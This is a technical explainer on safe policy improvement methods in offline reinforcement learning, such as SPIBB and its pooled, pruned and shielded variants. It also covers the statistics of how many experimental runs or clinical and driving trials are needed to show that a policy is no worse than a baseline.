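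In the grid, for example, the two-outcome formula would lower the threshold from 100 to 55. A lower threshold lets the method depart from the baseline sooner, as it did in all three test environments. In the grid, the version with beta intervals began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as ordinary SPIBB needed.

This does reduce the data requirement, but the unchanged guarantee is as uninformative as it was at a threshold of 20. At a threshold of 100, it still permits a loss of about 56 in the grid. The algorithm is also the same in every case, so a SPIBB user could have lowered the threshold from 100 to 55 without a new theorem and obtained the same policies. The experiments therefore show that lower thresholds worked well in three simulated environments, but they cannot show whether this was due to the better bound or to luck with a less cautious setting.

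### Using what is known about the environment

A general bound must hold for every environment of a given size. Real environments have structure, and a method given that structure can use one record to estimate several quantities.

One kind of structure is found in factored environments, where the next value of each state variable depends on only a few others. Suppose that in the hospital with eleven measurements, the next value of each one depends on the treatment, its own present value and two other measurements. There are then 3 × 2³ = 24 situations to learn about for each measurement, and 24,000 records, spread evenly, would provide 1,000 samples of each situation. Without this structure, the same records would provide only about four samples of each of the hospital's 6,144 state-treatment pairs.

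In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, Simão and Spaan (2019) adapted SPIBB to factored environments. They proved a bound that grows linearly with the number of parameters in the factored description instead of the number of states. In experiments, their method needed potentially ten times fewer samples than ordinary SPIBB to improve the policy.

That method has to know in advance which variables influence which. *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (2019), by the same researchers, has the algorithm learn the dependencies from the data. When the environment separated well into factors, the data requirement came closer to that of a method that knows the structure. It is doubtful that a patient's variables separate well, since blood pressure, lactate and urine output all respond to the same failing circulation.

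*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses another kind of knowledge, that certain actions have the same outcome probabilities in different states. For example, a robot on a slippery floor may slip equally often everywhere, even if nobody knows how often. In the paper's version of the grid, every move goes in the chosen direction with an unknown probability p and in each of the other three directions with probability (1 − p)/3. Ordinary SPIBB treats 2,000 recorded moves as about 20 samples for each of 100 pairs, while parametric SPIBB pools them into 2,000 samples of a single distribution. Parametric SPIBB can then change the policy for a pair once the pooled count reaches the threshold, even if the records contain that pair only once.

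The paper's other technique, pruning, removes actions that no optimal policy would use. It needs no data, only the rewards and a list of the possible transitions, without their probabilities. For each state, the algorithm calculates the highest return that the agent can guarantee even if every transition turns out as badly as possible. For each action, it calculates the return if everything afterwards turns out as well as possible, and it removes the action if this best case is below the state's guaranteed return. In an example from the paper, one choice in a state guarantees a return of at least 0, while another leads to dead ends worth about −200 whatever the probabilities are.

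Pruning helps because SPIBB otherwise has to keep taking a bad action at its baseline frequency until the data contain enough examples of it. In a simulated taxi problem, Engelen and colleagues used a baseline that takes the best action 95% of the time and divides the rest among five others. Each of those five occurs in about 1% of visits, so with a threshold of 200 examples, the method needs roughly 20,000 visits to a state before it can stop taking one of them there.

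They tested both techniques on five benchmarks with a threshold of 200.

| Benchmark | States | Actions | Effect of pooling | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | Over 100 times less data | None |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | 4 | Less data | None |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 5 | None (no shared probabilities) | Up to about 100 times less data |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | Less data | Up to about 100 times less data |
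| Rock-paper-scissors | 1,321 | 3 | Over 100 times less data | None |

Taxi was the only benchmark in which both techniques had an effect, and combining them worked best there. A more exact form of pruning uses an automated solver for systems of equations and inequalities to handle the unknown probabilities, but it was impractical. For a single state-action pair in the 25-state grid, one solver took six hours to determine that the pair could not be removed, and another had not finished after twelve.

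### What "orders of magnitude" refers to

Engelen and colleagues summarise their results as a gain in data efficiency of "multiple orders of magnitude while maintaining the same reliability guarantees". They measured this gain by how much data a method needs to reach a given performance at a threshold of 200. The guarantee at that threshold has to be assessed separately.

With an error probability of 0.05, the permitted loss is about 2,895 in the taxi problem and about 41 in rock-paper-scissors. A game of rock-paper-scissors has 20 rounds, each worth +1, 0 or −1. The opponent plays the move that would have beaten the player's previous one 40% of the time, and each of the others 30% of the time. The best reply therefore earns 0.1 per round on average and the worst loses 0.1, so the expected results of any two policies differ by at most about 4 over a game. Every policy therefore meets a guarantee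 of losing no more than 41. Raising the threshold to 1,000 reduces the permitted loss to about 19, which still excludes no policy. Since the permitted loss shrinks with the square root of the threshold, bringing it down to 1 would take a threshold of roughly 360,000.

Some runs ended below the baseline in three of the five benchmarks. The losses were more severe with pooling, because one wrong estimate then affects many state-action pairs at once. Engelen and colleagues report that the higher threshold suppressed this effect in rock-paper-scissors while keeping the savings in data. They also point out that all the losses stayed within the permitted amount, but the limits were so loose that the losses could hardly have exceeded them.

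Pooling can still greatly reduce the data needed for a meaningful guarantee when the shared structure is strong enough. The threshold stays the same, but all the pairs that share a distribution combine their samples to reach it. For a guarantee with ζ = 0.1 in the pooled grid, the beta intervals would require 12 million moves in total, instead of 12 million for each of 100 pairs. A fleet of warehouse robots might conceivably record that many moves. To pool its patients' data, a hospital would first have to know that different groups of patients respond to a treatment with exactly the same probabilities.

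The theory is less clear when only some pairs reach the pooled threshold. Engelen and colleagues say that SPIBB's proof carries over because pooling only merges identical experiments, which is true of a single step. But the proof by Laroche and colleagues needs recorded examples of long actions, which include the baseline's later steps. If a pair never appears in the records, they contain no example of what follows it, however accurately the pooled samples describe its immediate outcome.

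### Shields built from data

Galesloot and colleagues' shield deals with dangerous states, which the SPI criterion does not forbid. The user specifies the unsafe states, a set of target states, and the possible transitions.

The algorithm then uses the records to compute an interval for each transition probability, so that there is, say, a 90% probability that every interval contains the true value. For each action, it finds the highest probability within these intervals of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. If this worst case reaches a limit set by the user, the shield removes the action and splits its baseline probability equally among the remaining actions. SPIBB then improves this shielded baseline.

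Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield in simulations with thresholds of only three or seven samples and a risk limit of 20%, except in a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, where the limit was 1%. On small datasets, shielded methods generally did better than unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst cases. With enough data, the difference mostly disappeared. The effect was strongest in the maze, where the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. The paper plots these effects as curves and does not give percentages.

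On small datasets, much of the benefit probably comes from the information that the user supplies, because the intervals are too wide to add much. In the frozen lake problem, an 8 × 8 grid with holes, each of the four actions can end in up to three cells, which gives up to 768 transitions. To cover them all at once, the interval for a state-action pair with 20 samples has to extend 49 percentage points on either side of the estimate. With three samples, it covers the whole range from 0 to 100%. Narrowing it to five points on either side takes about 1,900 samples.

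Wide intervals also affect the safety guarantee, which requires at least one sufficiently safe action in every state. When no action meets the limit, the algorithm keeps the least risky one and any others close to it in risk. This fallback is sensible, but the theorem does not cover it.

The shield also does not reduce the amount of data needed to guarantee improvement. For the frozen lake, the SPIBB formula at a threshold of three permits a loss of about 475 times the largest possible return. The guarantee is also now relative to the shielded baseline, not the original one. If the shield removes a risky but valuable treatment, a policy can improve on the shielded baseline and still perform worse than the doctors did. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that the shield may block actions with high rewards and a small risk of failure.

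### Beyond tables of states

All the methods so far count samples in a table of states and actions, but real states often contain continuous measurements or images, so hardly any state occurs twice. *LexiSafe* (2026) instead trains function approximators offline, giving safety priority over reward, but the number of samples it needs still rises steeply with precision and horizon. To keep both safety violations and the performance shortfall below ε over a horizon of length T, its theory requires a number of samples proportional to T⁴/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the horizon multiplies the requirement by 16, and halving ε multiplies it by four. The requirement also grows with the size of the model and with the mismatch between the recorded data and the policy to be learned.

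*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) drops the restriction to existing records. Its algorithm learns a model of the environment while it acts, and each update can change an action's probability only by a limited factor. With a limit of 1.2, the new probability must lie between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old one. On a collection of Atari games, the method matched or exceeded strong competitors. It does not need full coverage of all states and actions because it collects new data after each update. Every intermediate policy therefore acts in the environment, which in a hospital would mean treating patients.

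Other researchers have adopted SPIBB's rule without the thresholds derived from its theory. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) uses the rule to find strategies in multiplayer games, and claims that a new strategy is no worse than the old one "up to estimation error". *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) applies it to children on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. Regression models estimate the value of each action, and where there are few records, the policy follows an estimate of what the clinicians did. Laroche and colleagues proved their theorem for finite environments with transition probabilities estimated by counting, so it does not automatically extend to values estimated by regression.

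## Why does checking a method's failure rate take thousands of runs?

Wienhöft and colleagues note that the threshold SPIBB's theory requires is often too large for practical use, so only experiments can show whether the method is safe at the thresholds people choose. One run provides very little evidence because it shows only whether the policy fell below the baseline by more than the tolerated loss ζ. The error probability δ limits how often this may happen over all possible datasets, so a tester has to draw many datasets and count the failures.

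The number of runs needed can be 59 or 100,000, depending on how small δ is, how close the method's failure rate is to the limit, and whether the tester also wants to know how bad the failures are.

### Passing a test without a failure

Suppose a method fails in exactly 5% of runs. Each run uses fresh data, so the runs are independent, and the chance that n of them all succeed is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 runs, that is 4.9%. If a method completes 59 runs without a failure, then either its failure rate is below 5% or the tester has seen a piece of luck with a chance of less than one in 20. For a general δ, and a tester who accepts a probability α of being fooled in this way, the requirement is (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ α. Solving for n gives

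n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − δ).

With α = 5%, usually called 95% confidence, checking a limit of δ = 5% takes 59 runs, δ = 1% takes 299 and δ = 0.1% takes 2,995. The number of runs is close to 3/δ when δ is small, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − δ) is close to −δ.

The two probabilities in the formula are easy to mix up. δ is how often the method returns a bad policy, and α is how often the test would pass a method that fails at rate δ.

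The zero-failure test rarely passes bad methods, but it also rejects many good ones. A method that fails only 1% of the time, a fifth of the 5% limit, has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 runs and so being rejected. A tester might blame bad luck and repeat the test, but a method with a 5% failure rate has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three such tests.

Planning more runs and allowing a few failures from the start works better. The table shows how often methods with different failure rates would pass each of three tests. Each test is designed so that a method with a 5% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing.

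| True failure rate | 59 runs, no failures allowed | 181 runs, up to 4 failures | 2,740 runs, up to about 118 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 55% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| 4% | 9% | 15% | 80% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For a method with a failure rate of 1%, tripling the number of runs almost removes the problem. A method at 4% also meets the limit, but it needs far more runs to prove it. In 2,740 runs, a method that fails 5% of the time would fail 137 times on average, and one that fails 4% of the time about 110 times. Both counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 or 11, so this is roughly the point at which the two ranges separate enough for a test. The number comes from the usual formula for comparing a rate p with a limit δ:

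n = ( ( 1.645·√(δ(1−δ)) + 0.842·√(p(1−p)) ) / (δ − p) )².

The constant 1.645 sets the one-sided significance level at 5%, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. Because the gap δ − p is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Distinguishing a failure rate of 4.5% from one of 5% takes about 11,400 runs.

### Measuring the worst 1%

Many SPI papers report how bad the failures are using the X%-CVaR, the mean performance over the worst X% of runs. This average uses only a small part of the experiment. For example, the worst 1% is 1,000 runs out of 100,000, ten out of 1,000 and three out of 300.

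In an invented example, a method returns a policy with a performance of 0.6 in 99.5% of runs and a useless policy with a performance of 0 in the other 0.5%. Half of the worst 1% of runs therefore return the useless policy, so the true 1%-CVaR is 0.3, below a baseline of 0.4. With 300 runs, the estimate is the average of the three worst. There is a 22% chance that no run returns the useless policy, in which case the estimate is 0.6. If one run does, the estimate is 0.4, with two it is 0.2, and with three or more it is 0. In more than half of such experiments, the method would look at least as good as the baseline even in its worst runs.

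| Runs | Runs in the worst 1% | Where at least 95% of estimates fall (true value 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 to 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.27 to 0.33 |

The CVaR is also a stricter standard than a limit on the failure rate. If 1% or more of the runs ended below the baseline, the worst 1% would all be below it, and so would their mean, which is the 1%-CVaR. A 1%-CVaR above the baseline therefore implies that fewer than 1% of the runs failed. But the 1%-CVaR can be below the baseline even when fewer than 1% of the runs fail, as the example shows.

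### The experiments with 100,000 repetitions

Laroche and colleagues used the 5 × 5 grid in which the baseline has a performance of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. In each of 100,000 repetitions, they generated datasets of ten sizes, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories. They trained a policy on each dataset with every method and setting in the comparison, then measured its performance in the true environment. All methods used the same datasets in each repetition, so none could look better because it had received more favorable data.

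Ordinary batch learning, which optimises in the estimated model, beat the baseline on average, but its mean performance did not rise steadily with more data and stayed well below 0.6. The 1%-CVaR showed that this was because the method produced catastrophic policies fairly often, sometimes even from very large datasets. A researcher who did only ten runs would probably have seen an improvement and recommended the method.

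Both versions of SPIBB were safe by the same measure, except for a slight loss by the version with a guarantee at a low threshold with datasets of ten trajectories. This result depended partly on which policy had collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues used data from a random policy instead of the baseline, both versions had unsafe runs at thresholds of 10 or less with datasets of 20 trajectories or fewer. Ordinary batch learning, by contrast, became safe from 100 trajectories on, because a random policy tries every action often enough.

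A method's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its failure rate. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), one of the competing methods, chooses policies by a lower confidence bound on their estimated performance, and its user sets the probability δ that the bound is wrong. Laroche and colleagues tried ten values of δ in three versions of HCPI and found the best compromise at δ = 0.9, which means a confidence of 10%. A "lower bound" at this level lies above the estimate, yet the worst 1% of HCPI's runs stayed close to the baseline.

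A second competitor, reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), subtracts a penalty from the reward of actions that are rare in the data. In theory, the penalty in this grid should be about 100 divided by the square root of the action's count. The numerator that worked was 0.003, more than 30,000 times smaller. At 0.004 the method became too cautious to approach the goal, and at 0.002 it behaved much like ordinary batch learning. The working value could not be derived from the theory, and finding it took a search over 21 values in an environment where every policy could be scored.

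In the second set of experiments, every repetition used a new, randomly generated environment with 50 states and four actions. Each action could lead to four states, and the only reward came from reaching the state that was hardest to get to. An appendix gives the number of states as 25, but Nadjahi and colleagues, whose paper has two authors in common with this one, confirm the main text's figure of 50. Laroche and colleagues also generated baselines at nine levels of quality, from slightly better than random to nearly optimal. To compare results across environments, they scored each policy on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the best policy is 1.

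With the weakest baselines, ordinary batch learning and RaMDP were the best methods both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, since almost any policy learned from data beats a nearly random one. With the strongest baselines, the methods had fairly close average performance, but only the SPIBB methods counted as safe in the worst 1%, and even they did somewhat worse. The results also depend on how small a share of the worst runs is examined. Nadjahi and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment 100,000 times for Soft-SPIBB and also looked at the worst 0.1%, or 100 runs. By that measure, RaMDP fell below the strongest baseline at almost every setting, so they used the worst 1% instead to show how its results depended on the penalty. Soft-SPIBB became slightly unsafe only with the strongest baseline and fewer than 20 trajectories.

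Laroche and colleagues print no error bars and write that "all the results that are visible to the naked eye are significant". This is true for the means. Performance in the grid lies between 0 and 0.6, so the standard error of a mean over 100,000 runs is below 0.001, while the baseline and the best policy are 0.2 apart. Estimates for the worst runs are less certain. For a method like the one in the invented example, the 1%-CVaR estimate could be off by almost 0.03 and the 0.1%-CVaR estimate by about 0.08, which would be visible on a plot. The large contrasts in the paper, such as the one between SPIBB and ordinary batch learning, are much too big to be explained by sampling error.

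All these runs took 24 hours on 100 processors, according to both Nadjahi and colleagues and Laroche and colleagues. That is 2,400 processor-hours, or at most 86 seconds for each of the 100,000 repetitions, including every method, setting and dataset size. Because each repetition took so little computing time, there was little reason to run fewer.

### A helicopter and 20 datasets

Runs take much more computation as soon as a method needs a neural network. Both papers also include a simulated helicopter task. The state is the helicopter's position and velocity, both continuous, and the agent chooses among nine combinations of thrust. An episode ends when the helicopter leaves the area or flies too fast. Leaving the area gives a reward between −1 and 10, depending on how close the helicopter is to the target corner, and flying too fast gives −1. The baseline scores about 2.3.

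A run with 10,000 samples took about an hour on a single graphics processor: five seconds to generate the data, 20 minutes to estimate how often similar states and actions occurred in it, 25 minutes to train the policy and 15 minutes to test it. At this rate, 100,000 runs of one method at one setting would take more than 11 years. The two papers report 300 runs, which Nadjahi and colleagues call necessary for reasonable estimates of safety. Laroche and colleagues used only 75 when searching over RaMDP's settings, to save computing time.

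In both papers, the 300 runs came from training 15 policies on each of 20 generated datasets, with different random starting points for the neural network. If a dataset is misleading, all 15 policies trained on it may be bad, so the runs are not 300 independent tests of the method. Since δ refers to the datasets the baseline could have produced, training 15 policies on the same dataset can't replace using 15 datasets.

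How much information is lost depends on how much of the variation between runs comes from the dataset and how much from the training. If r is the share that comes from the dataset, the 300 runs are worth about

300 / (1 + 14·r)

independent ones when estimating a mean. That is 300 if the dataset makes no difference, 125 if it accounts for a tenth of the variation, 38 for half and 20 for all of it.

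Neither paper reports r, but the dataset clearly matters. In a preliminary experiment with a single dataset, Laroche and colleagues found that DQN, the standard neural-network method on which theirs is based, reached a mean of 1.7. In the main experiment its mean was −0.5, and they noticed only afterwards that the first dataset had been favourable. Training also matters, since separate DQN training runs on that first dataset produced very different policies. Nadjahi and colleagues later reported a mean of 0.22 for DQN with the same number of samples, but they used different software, so the choice of 20 datasets is only one possible reason for the difference.

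Dependence between runs most weakens claims about rare failures. If 300 independent runs had no failures, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But if the dataset alone decides whether a run fails, those 300 runs count as only 20 independent successes, one per dataset, and the failure rate could be as high as 14%. The papers report the 10%-CVaR for this task, which is the average of the worst 30 runs. Two bad datasets with 15 trainings each would be enough to account for all 30.

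Separate datasets would not have taken much more computing time. The slowest step in preparing a dataset is counting, which takes 20 minutes, so another 280 datasets of 10,000 samples would have added about 93 hours in total, regardless of how many methods and settings were then trained on them. By comparison, training and testing a single setting 300 times already took about 200 hours.

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) used the same task, with 1,000 separate datasets for each method. It tested whether SPIBB still works when the baseline policy is unknown and has to be estimated from the records, as with doctors' decisions. It also reported the share of runs in which the new policy scored above the baseline's average, which the two earlier papers did not report.

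| Method | Above baseline, 3,000 samples | Above baseline, 10,000 samples | Mean, 10,000 samples | 1%-quantile, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-SPIBB | 99.0% | 100% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 99.6% | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| SPIBB | 92.8% | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| RaMDP | 0.6% | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| DQN | 0.1% | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

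(The estimated baselines in this table come from a neural network. The 1%-quantile is the value that 1% of runs fall below. Unlike the CVaR, it does not depend on how far below it they fall.)

These figures can be compared directly with the SPI criterion if the tolerated loss is zero. With 10,000 samples, Soft-SPIBB beat the baseline in all 1,000 runs, so its failure rate in this task is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. With 3,000 samples, SPIBB fell short of the baseline in 72 of 1,000 runs, which puts its failure rate between about 5.6% and 8.8%, above a 5% limit. Most of its shortfalls were small, since only 1% of its policies scored more than 0.37 below the baseline's 2.27 (the 1%-quantile was 1.90). RaMDP is the clearest example of a misleading mean, because with 10,000 samples it had a higher average than SPIBB with an estimated baseline but fell short of the baseline in one run out of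 eight.

The helicopter results also include measurement error, which experiments on the grid can avoid. In a small environment with known probabilities, a researcher can calculate a policy's performance exactly. In the helicopter task, the only way to measure performance is to let the policy fly for a while and average the results, so the measurement depends partly on luck. Nadjahi and colleagues report a mean of 2.30 for the baseline and a 10%-CVaR of 1.59. The baseline was the same policy every time, so the whole difference is measurement error.

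If these errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation was about 0.4. In the results of Simão and colleagues, where the baseline's 1%-quantile is 2.18 and its mean 2.27, it was about 0.04. Reducing the error to a tenth takes roughly 100 times as much testing per policy. Without that extra testing, an experiment records some failures that never happened and misses some that did. In the 2019 papers, the noise mostly made the new methods look worse. With 10,000 samples, Soft-SPIBB's 10%-CVaR was still above the baseline's mean, at 2.69, even though measurement error had probably lowered it.

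### Run counts compared

The next table compares these experiments with two others. Its last column uses the zero-failure rule to give the highest failure rate that would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with seeing no failures. These figures are limits on what each experiment could show, not the methods' actual results.

| Source | Experiment | Runs per setting | Runs in the worst 1% | Failure rate left open by a perfect record |
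|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Website advertising | 10 | None | 26% |
| Laroche and colleagues | Grid and random environments | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.003% |
| Laroche and colleagues | Helicopter | 300, from 20 datasets | 3 | 1% to 14% |
| Nadjahi and colleagues | Random environments | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.003% |
| Nadjahi and colleagues | Helicopter | 300, from 20 datasets | 3 | 1% to 14% |
| Simão and colleagues | Random environments | 250,000 | 2,500 | 0.001% |
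| Simão and colleagues | Helicopter | 1,000 | 10 | 0.3% |
| *Policy Learning with Abstention* | Rate of false alarms | More than 2,000 | About 20 | 0.15% |

The number of repetitions depends more on how long each one takes than on any statistical requirement. The same researchers used 100,000 repetitions when each took about a minute and 300 when each took an hour, even though the methods with neural networks have no theorem supporting them and arguably need more testing.

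*Policy Learning with Abstention* uses 2,000 repetitions, which is reasonable for its purpose. If the true rate of false alarms were 5%, the observed rate would usually fall between 4% and 6%. That is precise enough to detect a method whose true rate is far above the promised 5%, but not one whose true rate is 5.5%.

### Are 100,000 runs necessary?

Checking that a method fails less than 5% of the time takes a few hundred runs if its true failure rate is comfortably below that limit, and a few thousand if it is 4%. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 9,200 if the tester allows up to four. Tens of thousands of runs are meant for measuring the worst outcomes. Laroche and colleagues wanted to know how bad the worst 1% of policies were for each method at each dataset size.

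Comparing two methods also takes more runs than checking one. Suppose one method fails 1% of the time and another 2%. With separate datasets, a researcher needs about 2,300 runs of each method to detect this difference with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Running both methods on the same datasets, as Laroche and colleagues did, can reduce the number. The comparison then depends only on the datasets on which exactly one method fails. In the most favourable case, where the better method fails only on datasets on which the other also fails, about 800 datasets are enough.

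Some differences in these papers are so small that detecting them takes this many runs. In the random environments, Simão and colleagues found to their surprise that Soft-SPIBB did slightly better with an estimated baseline than with the true one. Most readers would have put this down to chance after 300 runs, but after 250,000 it needs an explanation. Theirs is that errors in the estimate sometimes favour the better action, and that when they favour a worse one, the algorithm can often avoid the state in question.

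The more settings a researcher tests, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by chance. If 20 settings all fail 5% of the time and each gets its own 59-run test, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. Reducing α from 5% to 0.25% for each test brings the overall risk back to 5%. That increases the 59 runs to only 117, because α appears inside a logarithm, but the test for telling 4% from 5% grows from 2,740 runs to about 6,000. Alternatively, the researcher can choose a setting using one set of runs and test it on new ones, which also removes the bias from picking the setting with the luckiest results. This bias is tiny with 100,000 runs, but it may not be with 75 or 300.

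A claim that a method is safe everywhere has the opposite problem, because a good method can easily fail at least one of the many tests. Laroche and colleagues judged the SPIBB variant safe for all nine baseline qualities and all eight dataset sizes in the random environments, which makes 72 combinations. An unsafe combination is no more likely to pass than before, so α can stay at 5%. But a good method that fails 0.1% of the time in every combination has only about a 1.4% chance of passing all 72 tests with 59 separate runs each. With 181 runs each and up to four failures allowed, it would almost certainly pass them all.

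Each of the 100,000 repetitions on random environments used a new environment, so the results are averages over environments, while the SPI criterion applies to each one separately. More repetitions of the same kind would not have fixed this weakness. A failure rate of 1% could mean that the method fails 1% of the time in every environment, or that it fails every time in one environment out of 100 and never in the others. A hospital has only one environment and would need to know which of these was true. Dividing the same 100,000 runs into 1,000 datasets for each of 100 environments would have shown this with little extra work.

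## How many live trials does it take to show that one new policy is no worse?

When a hospital applies an SPI method to its records, it gets one new policy. Its doctors care more about whether this policy is safe for their patients than about how often the method fails over all possible datasets. They could find out by treating one group of patients under the new policy and another under the old one. If treatment succeeds for 80% of patients under the old policy and 82% under the new one, they would need about 6,000 patients in each group to compare the policies reliably.

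### "No worse" as a hypothesis

A test of superiority starts from the null hypothesis that the new policy is no better than the old one. To rule out harm, the hospital needs a different null hypothesis,

ρ(π₁) ≤ ρ(π₀) − ζ,

which means that the new policy falls short of the baseline by at least the tolerated loss. Rejecting it shows non-inferiority: the new policy may be slightly worse, but by less than ζ. This is the condition inside the SPI criterion, applied to a single policy.

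One confidence interval for the difference in performance, new minus old, can test both superiority and non-inferiority. The new policy is superior if the whole interval lies above zero, and non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −ζ, even when it includes zero.

Finding no significant difference between two policies does not show that the new one is no worse. Suppose 40 of 50 patients recover under each policy. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in recovery rates extends about 16 percentage points either side of zero, so the new policy could be 16 points worse. A hospital could call it non-inferior only if it would tolerate a loss of more than 16 points.

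The test's error probability is separate from δ. It reflects chance variation in which patients enter the trial and how they respond, while δ covers chance in which records the method learned from.

The hospital has to fix the margin ζ before the trial, because almost any policy would count as non-inferior if the margin were large enough. Small losses can also add up over repeated updates. If each new policy only has to come within two points of its predecessor, five updates could lower performance by up to ten points even though every one passed. Comparing each policy with the original baseline avoids this.

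### The sample size for two groups

The average outcome of n patients varies by chance, and so does the difference between two such averages. Its standard error is √((σ₀² + σ₁²)/n), where σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of a single outcome under the old and the new policy. For a significant result at the two-sided 5% level, the observed difference has to lie 1.96 standard errors beyond the boundary of the null hypothesis. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that. Calling the distance from the boundary to the true difference d and solving for n gives the number of trials in each group:

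n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ₀² + σ₁²) / d².

In a superiority test, d is the true difference ρ(π₁) − ρ(π₀). A non-inferiority test lowers the boundary by ζ, so d is the true difference plus ζ.

An outcome that is either success or failure has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. For rates of 80% and 82%, the variances are 0.16 and 0.148, and d is 0.02. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.308 / 0.0004, or about 6,000 patients per group and 12,000 in all. The next table varies this example but keeps the old policy's success rate at 80%.

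| What the trial should show | True success rate of the new policy | d | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | 82% | 2 points | 6,000 |
| Superiority | 81% | 1 point | 24,600 |
| Non-inferiority, ζ = 2 points | 82% | 4 points | 1,500 |
| Non-inferiority, ζ = 2 points | 80% | 2 points | 6,300 |
| Non-inferiority, ζ = 2 points | 79% | 1 point | 25,600 |
| Non-inferiority, ζ = 1 point | 80% | 1 point | 25,100 |

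As with runs, halving d roughly quadruples the number needed. Showing non-inferiority takes far fewer patients than showing superiority if the new policy is better, but not if it is only as good. This hospital would accept a policy that is one point worse, but showing that such a policy is acceptable would take more than 50,000 patients in total. All these figures are based on a one-in-five chance that an acceptable policy fails its trial. Reducing that chance to one in ten raises the 6,000 to about 8,100.

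The number of trials needed is proportional to the variance of the outcomes. A laboratory can reduce this variance by testing two robot policies from the same starting positions, because differences in difficulty between the positions affect both policies alike and partly cancel. A doctor can't do this, because the same patient can't be treated twice from the same starting point. When successes are rare, the variance is small, but the difference between the two policies' success rates is usually even smaller. In Thomas's advertising example, the click rates were about 4.3 and 5.0 per thousand visits. If every visit counts as an independent trial, telling these rates apart takes about 148,000 visits per group.

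A hospital could run a smaller trial by taking the old policy's success rate from its records. If that rate were known exactly, the trial would need about 3,000 patients, all under the new policy, instead of 12,000 in two groups. But the patients in the records may differ from those in the trial. For example, they may have been sicker, or treated before some other improvement in care. Randomly assigning patients to the two policies over the same period removes this problem.

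### Harm that the average hides

Suppose severe complications occur in 1 of every 2,000 patients under the old policy and 1 of every 1,000 under the new one, while the success rates are again 80% and 82%. Even if the hospital scores a success as 1, an ordinary failure as 0 and a severe complication as −10, the new policy has the higher average return, about 0.81 against 0.795. In a trial with 6,000 patients per group, there would be about three severe complications under the old policy and six under the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting this doubling reliably takes about 47,000 patients per group.

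The hospital could instead test whether the rate of severe complications is below a fixed limit. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 patients without a severe complication would show a rate below one in 1,000. But a policy with a true rate of one in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of causing no severe complications in 3,000 patients.

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of this problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 rates for American drivers, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

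| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

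The figure in the first row is about three divided by the human rate. The second is the number of events needed for that precision, (1.96/0.2)² = 96, divided by the same rate. The third uses the sample-size formula with a single group and a one-sided test, so 1.645 replaces 1.96. For rare events, the variance per mile equals the rate. With a human rate of 1.09 and a true rate of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, the result is 11.3 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock use the variance at the lower rate throughout. Using the human rate's variance to set the significance threshold would raise the figure to about 13 billion.

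A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year. It would need about 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and more than 500 years to drive the 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 215 billion miles, which would take nearly 10,000 years. Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles for the 20% improvement, but a test of that length has a power of only 50%.

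They note that a non-inferiority test might need fewer miles if society accepted cars slightly more dangerous than human drivers and the cars were expected to be safer. The reduction can be large and still leave the test impractical. With a margin of 20% and a true improvement of 20%, the distance d doubles, which cuts the requirement to a quarter, or 2.8 billion miles and about 130 years.

These calculations treat the human death rate as a known constant. With 32,719 deaths in 2013, chance alone would move the rate by only about half a percent. A bigger problem is that the rate changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Drivers also fail to report many injuries and crashes, so a test fleet that recorded every one would look worse by comparison.

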